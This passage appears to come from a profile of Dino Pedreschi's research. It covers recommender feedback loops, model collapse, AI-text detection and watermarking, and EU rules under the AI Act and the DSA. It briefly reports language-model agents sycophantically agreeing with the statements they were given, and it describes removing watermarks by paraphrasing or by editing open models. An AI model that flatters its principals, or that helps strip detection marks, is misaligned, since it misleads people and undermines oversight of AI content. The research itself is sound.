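Pappalardo and others have since studied the loop in cities, without Pedreschi as a co-author. After an earlier simulation of New York and Tokyo, Pappalardo and Giovanni Mauro worked with Weng, Chen and colleagues on *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026), which models where people eat in Boston, Chicago, Detroit and San Francisco. They took the daily schedules of 4,000 to 8,000 real residents per city from phone location data, and let a recommender choose the restaurant for each food trip from those within reach that still had capacity. They retrained the recommender every week for three simulated years and compared the results with those of an identical recommender trained only once.

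The researchers measured segregation by the mix of incomes among the people who ate near each resident. The score is 0 if all four income quarters are equally represented and 1 if everyone nearby comes from the same quarter. A mix of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would score 0.27, close to the 0.291 they observed in Boston without a recommender. The table gives their Boston results.

| What the recommender suggests | Accuracy in predicting past visits | Segregation | Restaurants left without simulated visitors |
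|---|---|---|---|
| Places the person visits most | 0.322 | 0.353 | 45.8% |
| Places that share customers with the person's usual ones | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21.0% |
| Places popular with similar people | 0.271 | 0.225 | 61.8% |
| Places people generally go next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47.1% |

In all four cities, the most accurate recommender also segregated people the most. It predicts well because people tend to return to familiar places, and then it keeps sending them back. A company that chose its algorithm by accuracy alone would pick this one. But the recommenders that best mixed people of different incomes also crowded them into fewer restaurants.

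Retraining caused 55% to 75% of the loss of visits. A restaurant with no visits for four months drops out of the training data, and the recommender never suggests it again. When Weng and colleagues boosted less popular places in the Boston rankings, the number of unvisited restaurants fell by more than half, but accuracy also fell by up to 15%.

The figures probably overstate the effect in real cities. In the main simulations, residents follow the recommender on every food trip. A restaurant counted as "unvisited" has lost only its simulated customers, and many other people in the location data still eat there. The comparison between algorithms is more reliable, because their ranking on segregation in Boston stayed the same when fewer people followed the recommendations.

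### Language models that influence each other

Pedreschi and his co-authors also studied opinion change among AI agents in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025). They had 140 language-model agents debate the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same after all its parts have been replaced. The agents held opinions on a seven-point scale and argued in pairs. One agent tried to persuade the other, which could accept the argument and move a step towards the persuader's opinion, reject it and move a step away, or ignore it.

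The agents nearly always ended up agreeing with whichever statement the researchers had given them. One population was told that the ship was the same and the other that it was different, so the two reached opposite conclusions. The preprint called this sycophancy. The published version, Cau and Pansanella (2025), *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, rejected that description because agents were more easily persuaded by arguments for the statement than by arguments against it. The agents also did not follow the bounded confidence rule, so the 2019 model is a poor guide to their behaviour.

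Erica Cau, Andrea Failla and Rossetti later put such agents into networks. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), they found that mixed networks helped opinions converge, while networks of like-minded agents could keep them apart. This resembles the 2019 result, but the pattern varied with the language model. Such agents are useful for studying what happens when AI systems talk to each other, but they are weak evidence about people.

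*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), an experiment with 266 participants, directly studied how people and a chatbot influence each other. People's opinions shifted only slightly over several turns of conversation, while the chatbot's answers changed considerably.

Training data creates a slower feedback loop. As AI-generated text makes up more of the web, developers will increasingly train new models on the output of old ones. Pedreschi and colleagues warn that this can lead to "model collapse", in which a model performs worse and its language becomes less varied. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Nature* in 2024 by training successive models on their predecessors' text.

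Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that collapse depends on discarding the original data. In a simple statistical model, they proved that if each generation's output replaces the previous data, the error after ten generations is ten times the first generation's error, but if the output is added to the old data, the error never exceeds about 1.6 times that of the first. Collapse is therefore less likely for developers who keep their old datasets, though the result doesn't rule out a gradual loss of variety.

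The Pisa group has proposed a remedy that does not require developers to know which texts people wrote. In *Learning by Surprise*, Daniele Gambetta, Gizem Gezici, Giannotti, Pedreschi, Knott and Pappalardo suggested that models collapse when they train on text they can easily predict. They therefore selected the texts that the model predicted least well to train on, and found this at least as effective as adding human-written data. A text can be hard to predict because it is garbled or false, so developers would still need another check on quality.

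### Who owns the "means of recommendation"

"Human-AI Coevolution" raises a political question about the feedback loop. It adapts Karl Marx's question about who owns the means of production, and asks who owns the "means of recommendation", the platforms whose recommenders influence the most people.

They argue that recommenders strongly influence individual choices, and that these choices add up to collective outcomes such as traffic jams, concentrated markets and polarised politics. Whoever controls the recommenders therefore has some power over those outcomes. They add that a few large companies own the recommenders and tune them for profit and for the individual user's benefit, with little regard for common goods. Because the feedback loop can reinforce the effects with each round, they conclude that governments should redistribute the means of recommendation among many smaller companies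 and society more broadly.

The evidence for the first premise varies by subject. Leonia shows that recommenders can redirect large numbers of people, and the X experiments found real but modest effects on opinion. The second premise is hard to dispute for traffic but much less certain for polarisation, on which the Facebook and Instagram experiments found no effect.

The proposed remedy, breaking up the platforms, is weaker than the diagnosis. Three apps sent drivers through Leonia, and thirty competing apps could have done the same if each had looked for the quickest route. A single operator might even find it easier to spread the traffic out. Ownership does not fully explain political bias either. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. In the restaurant simulations, changing the ranking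 rule was enough to change the outcome. A breakup might still make it harder for one owner to influence a whole country, but that is a different benefit from preventing harmful feedback loops.

The authors partly anticipate the objection that their political claims go further than the data support. They say they are not offering a full political economy of AI, and that existing research may overestimate or underestimate its unequal effects. They also admit that most studies record what users chose but not what the recommender had shown them, and that outsiders don't know how often platforms retrain their systems. To measure coevolution, researchers would need to follow the same system over many rounds, with data on the recommendations, users' responses and the retraining that followed. Platforms own most of these records and rarely publish them.

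## What he wants the law to require

Pedreschi told ReImagine in 2023 that regulation of AI is "absolutely necessary". He favoured risk-based rules, which place heavier duties on services that could do more harm. In his experience, the big platforms had made "a lot of promises of voluntary collaboration with zero results".

"Zero" is an exaggeration, because Meta agreed to work with academics on experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. But Meta could have refused, and outsiders could have done nothing about it. Pedreschi and his colleagues want legal duties that do not depend on a company's goodwill.

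### A detector for every public model

Pedreschi and Alistair Knott made their most detailed proposal through a project on social media that they led at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The project published *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023) in July. A journal version, *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023), followed in October. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in AI, signed both.

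They proposed that nobody should release a generative AI model to the public without first demonstrating a reliable way to detect its output. The developer would also have to offer this as a free public tool. A user could submit any text or image and learn whether that model had produced all or part of it.

Readers increasingly cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text. They often need to know, even when the machine's text is just as good. A teacher marking an essay wants to know what the student has learned, and a patient reading a doctor's advice wants to know how carefully anyone checked it. The GPAI report claimed a general right to this information. The journal version relies more on specific needs like these, and compares the rule to food labelling, where the law requires information that buyers need without giving them a right to know everything.

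Laws can require people to label the AI content they share, but dishonest people will leave the label off, so readers need their own tool for detecting it. Knott and colleagues argue that a tool that examines only the finished text will get worse as models learn to write more like people. Reliable detection needs support built into the model, which only the developer can add, so they conclude that the law should make developers responsible for it.

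A developer that supports detection when its rivals don't may lose customers. A follow-up paper, *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024), cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had an internal detector for ChatGPT's text for two years without releasing it. In a survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it supported detection and a rival didn't. If the report is right, it is good evidence for a rule that applies to every company at once.

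The GPAI report found a partial precedent in GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019 while outside partners studied the risks. Detectors were about 95% accurate on texts of around 200 words, but accuracy fell as low as 74% when someone had adapted the model to a particular subject. OpenAI did not make detection a formal condition of release, and did not repeat the staged process for its next models.

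The proposed rule leaves out simple tools such as spelling checkers, and models whose output stays inside one client company. It also exempts firms that build products on someone else's model, because the original developer's detector would still recognise the output.

### Three ways to detect AI text

One method is a watermark, a hidden pattern that the model adds as it writes. In a scheme by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which the proposal cites, the program splits the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before choosing each token (a word or part of a word). The split depends on the previous token, and the program makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a detector that has the rule can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

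Watermarks work badly on short texts. If each list contains half the vocabulary, a human writer will use about 100 green tokens in a 200-token text, and will reach 130 by chance in only about one text in 75,000. In a 20-token text, the same proportion is 13 green tokens, which a human writer will reach by chance in about one text in eight.

Another method looks for statistical traces and needs no help from the developer. For instance, a model tends to assign a higher probability to a sentence it generated than to slight rewordings of it, which is less often true of sentences written by people. Knott and colleagues expect this kind of detection to fail as models improve.

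They thought a third method deserved more attention. The developer keeps a private log of everything the model generates, and the detector searches it for matches, much as plagiarism software does. The search can still find paraphrased text if it compares meaning as well as wording. However, the developer would have to store text from a vast number of private conversations, a drawback that the 2023 paper does not discuss.

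The group wanted the law to require a reliable mechanism without naming a method, so that developers could change methods as the technology changed.

### False accusations

How far to trust a detector depends on the share of essays that are AI-written, as well as on its error rates. Suppose it catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 90 of them and 9 of the 900 human essays, so 90 of its 99 flags are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 are AI-written, it flags 9 of those and about 10 human essays, so about half of the students it flags are innocent.

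Lowering the rate of false flags to 0.1% would make about nine in ten flags correct, even in the second case. This supports Knott and colleagues' 2024 view that developers should concentrate on minimising false positives. They also wanted checks on whether these errors affect some groups more than others. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. Those detectors relied on statistical traces, so the figure does not apply to watermarks.

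Knott and colleagues suggest that when an essay is flagged, the teacher should question the student about it. That would protect many innocent students, but a nervous student might still do badly.

### Evasion and open models

Anyone can run a watermarked text through a paraphrasing program, which may destroy the watermark. The 2023 paper acknowledges that its rule "will not lead to a perfect detection system" and predicts a continuing contest between detection and evasion. It therefore proposes requiring a detector that is reliable against the evasion methods known at the time. It also suggests that paraphrasing services could record where their source text came from.

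If evasion outpaces detection and no detector is reliable, a strict rule requiring one before release would keep every new model off the market. If regulators instead accept the best detector available, the public may get one that doesn't work. The 2023 proposal leaves the acceptable level of error to those who interpret the law, and their decision would determine how strict the rule is.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are harder still, because a user can remove the code that adds the watermark. Knott and colleagues replied that most open models derive from a few well-known ones, whose licences could require detection and whose developers could make the code hard to remove. They accepted that state-backed groups and other determined offenders would ignore the rule.

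By 2024 they had gone further and recommended regulation to prevent the open release of new "frontier" models, the most capable ones. This would help detection, but it would also stop researchers from freely examining and adapting those models, and it would not affect models already in circulation. Better detection alone seems too small a benefit to justify the restriction, though the group also cited other authors' arguments about the risks of open release.

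The GPAI report briefly addresses the debate about more extreme dangers. It calls its rule "one possible aspect" of the governance system sought in the 2023 open letter that proposed a six-month pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. In a comparison with arms-control treaties, Knott and colleagues wrote that foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, "don't pose direct risks to life and limb". Neither the report nor the two later papers take a position on the pause or on losing control of AI.

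### Duties for media and search companies

In the 2024 paper, Knott and colleagues expect that once the detectors exist, schools and many businesses will use them voluntarily to protect their reputations. Social media companies have less reason to, so the researchers recommend a law requiring them to check every post and label the AI-generated ones. Platforms would also limit the reach of users who publish large amounts of AI content only for advertising revenue, and let users opt out of AI content altogether.

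Newspapers and broadcasters would check and label what they publish, even after a human editor had reviewed it. Search engines would push down or remove sites made up largely of unlabelled AI text. When no reliable detector was available, media companies would have to tell their audiences, who might otherwise assume that unlabelled text was written by a person.

Knott and colleagues suggest that the right to free speech may protect such posts less than others. They argue that if Joe posts a text that an AI system wrote from scratch, restricting it may not limit his expression, because he did not express it. But people often express themselves in words they did not write, for example by sharing a slogan or a poem. Joe may have chosen the text because it puts his opinion better than he could.

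### What European law now requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. It covers text, images, audio and video, but exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's material. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". This qualification lets a company keep its model on the market when perfect detection is impossible, which avoids the difficulty with the 2023 proposal.

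The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems that came onto the market from that date. The grace period for older systems has also ended; it ran until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Companies that do not comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

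Pedreschi helped to write the European Commission's practical guidance, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). He was a vice-chair, under Kalina Bontcheva of the University of Sheffield, of the working group that drafted its rules for AI providers. Signing the Code is voluntary and does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act.

Signatories must normally mark images, audio, video and formatted documents with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. Signatories must test their marking methods before putting a system on the market, and they must provide free detection tools. By 2 February 2027 they must also adopt a way for detectors from different companies to work together, so that users do not have to try each one in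 turn.

The Code allows companies to keep a private log, the method Knott and Pedreschi had promoted, with privacy safeguards, but they cannot rely on it alone. The Code also treats detection from statistical traces as too immature to meet the Act's standards, which fits the 2023 argument that developers must build support for detection into their models.

The public has less access to the detector than in the 2023 proposal. As long as text watermarks remain less reliable than other markings, signatories may restrict it to verified experts, including journalists, researchers and educational organisations. An ordinary reader might therefore have no way to check an article, though a school could still check an essay.

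The Code also sets no maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their detectors using internal benchmarks and industry practice. Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, had already pointed out how hard it is to turn the Act's four standards into measurable tests. Without a common figure for false positives, a teacher cannot do the calculation about the 1,000 essays.

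Anthropic began marking the text of its Claude models worldwide on 2 August but had not released a detector by the middle of that month, according to The Next Web (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that the mark can also appear on text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread or translated. CEPA raised this problem, which especially affects people who use AI to correct their writing in a second language. The 2024 paper had proposed that developers, who can see the prompts, leave the watermark off when a person did much of the work.

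Some critics also objected that watermarks must make writing worse because they influence word choice. Pedreschi and Bontcheva rejected this, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. Bontcheva said quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the threshold is 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Google's test of a similar watermark on almost 20 million Gemini responses supports them, since users rated marked answers as highly as unmarked ones.

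### Whether the proposal influenced the AI Act

Most of the evidence that the 2023 proposal shaped Article 50 comes from its authors. In an undated talk, *New provisions and methods for detecting AI-generated content*, Knott said that the Act had "incorporated" it. The 2024 paper calls the proposal influential, and the 2023 paper reports "some reference" to it in amendments the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023. But the GPAI report came out in July, so any influence on those amendments must have come through earlier drafts or conversations. The group does thank European Commission officials for discussions.

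The final Act is closer to the proposal than the June amendments were. A binding article requires AI content to be detectable, and the preamble lists logging among the possible methods. However, lawmakers could have taken the general idea from elsewhere, since China had adopted rules on marking AI content in 2022 and the open letter on pausing AI had also called for watermarks. The proposal may well have had some influence, but these sources do not show how much.

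The EU AI Office named Pedreschi vice-chair of Working Group 1 on the Code. He said in the University of Pisa's *EU AI Office Names Dino Pedreschi Vice-Chair of Working Group 1* that the work had already inspired similar initiatives, particularly in California, "where we are collaborating with local lawmakers".

### A right to explanation

Pedreschi and his co-authors also had a legal reason for their work on black-box models. In *Open the Black Box* (2018), they wrote that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) introduced, to some extent, a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

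Lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain decisions of this kind. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that this meant a general description of the system. The GDPR mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in its preamble, which is not binding. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights, such as the right to contest a decision, so the GDPR does provide a right to explanation.

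The EU's Court of Justice largely supported the second view in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which would weigh her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

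The Court suggested that a company might meet its duty by telling a person to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual rules that LORE produces. But an explanation from a surrogate model may not describe the principles the company "actually applied", so a lender should at least check each counterfactual against its real model, as the 2022 version of LORE does.

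The right is also narrower than the Pisa group's scientific aim. It applies only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If a bank employee seriously considers a model's advice before refusing a loan, the right may not apply, even if the model is a black box.

### Researchers' access to platform data

The GPAI social media project began with recommenders and later turned to AI-generated content. In 2021 it proposed that outside researchers work with platforms on experiments like those the companies already run internally. In these experiments, a platform shows different versions of its recommender to randomly chosen users and compares what they do next. The aim was to find out whether recommenders draw people towards violent extremist material, but such a study needed the companies' consent.

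The EU's Digital Services Act now requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers access to some of their data. Under Article 40, a researcher who wants unpublished data applies to a national regulator. The researcher must show independence from commercial interests, adequate data security, and a project that concerns one of the Act's "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights. If the regulator in the platform's home country approves, it orders the platform to supply the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes to the order, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers have been able to apply since 29 October 2025.

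Researchers can request public data, such as posts and view counts, directly from a platform. Platforms' legal duty to provide these data does not guarantee that researchers will get them. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this kind of access.

The new rules could give researchers records of what a recommender showed its users. The coevolution paper identified the lack of such records as a major gap in the evidence. The rules do not let researchers order a platform to run a new experiment, so the 2021 proposal still depends on platforms' cooperation. Google Maps is large enough to fall under the Act, but to get its data, a researcher studying traffic jams like those in Leonia would have to connect them to one of the Act's listed systemic risks, perhaps public health.
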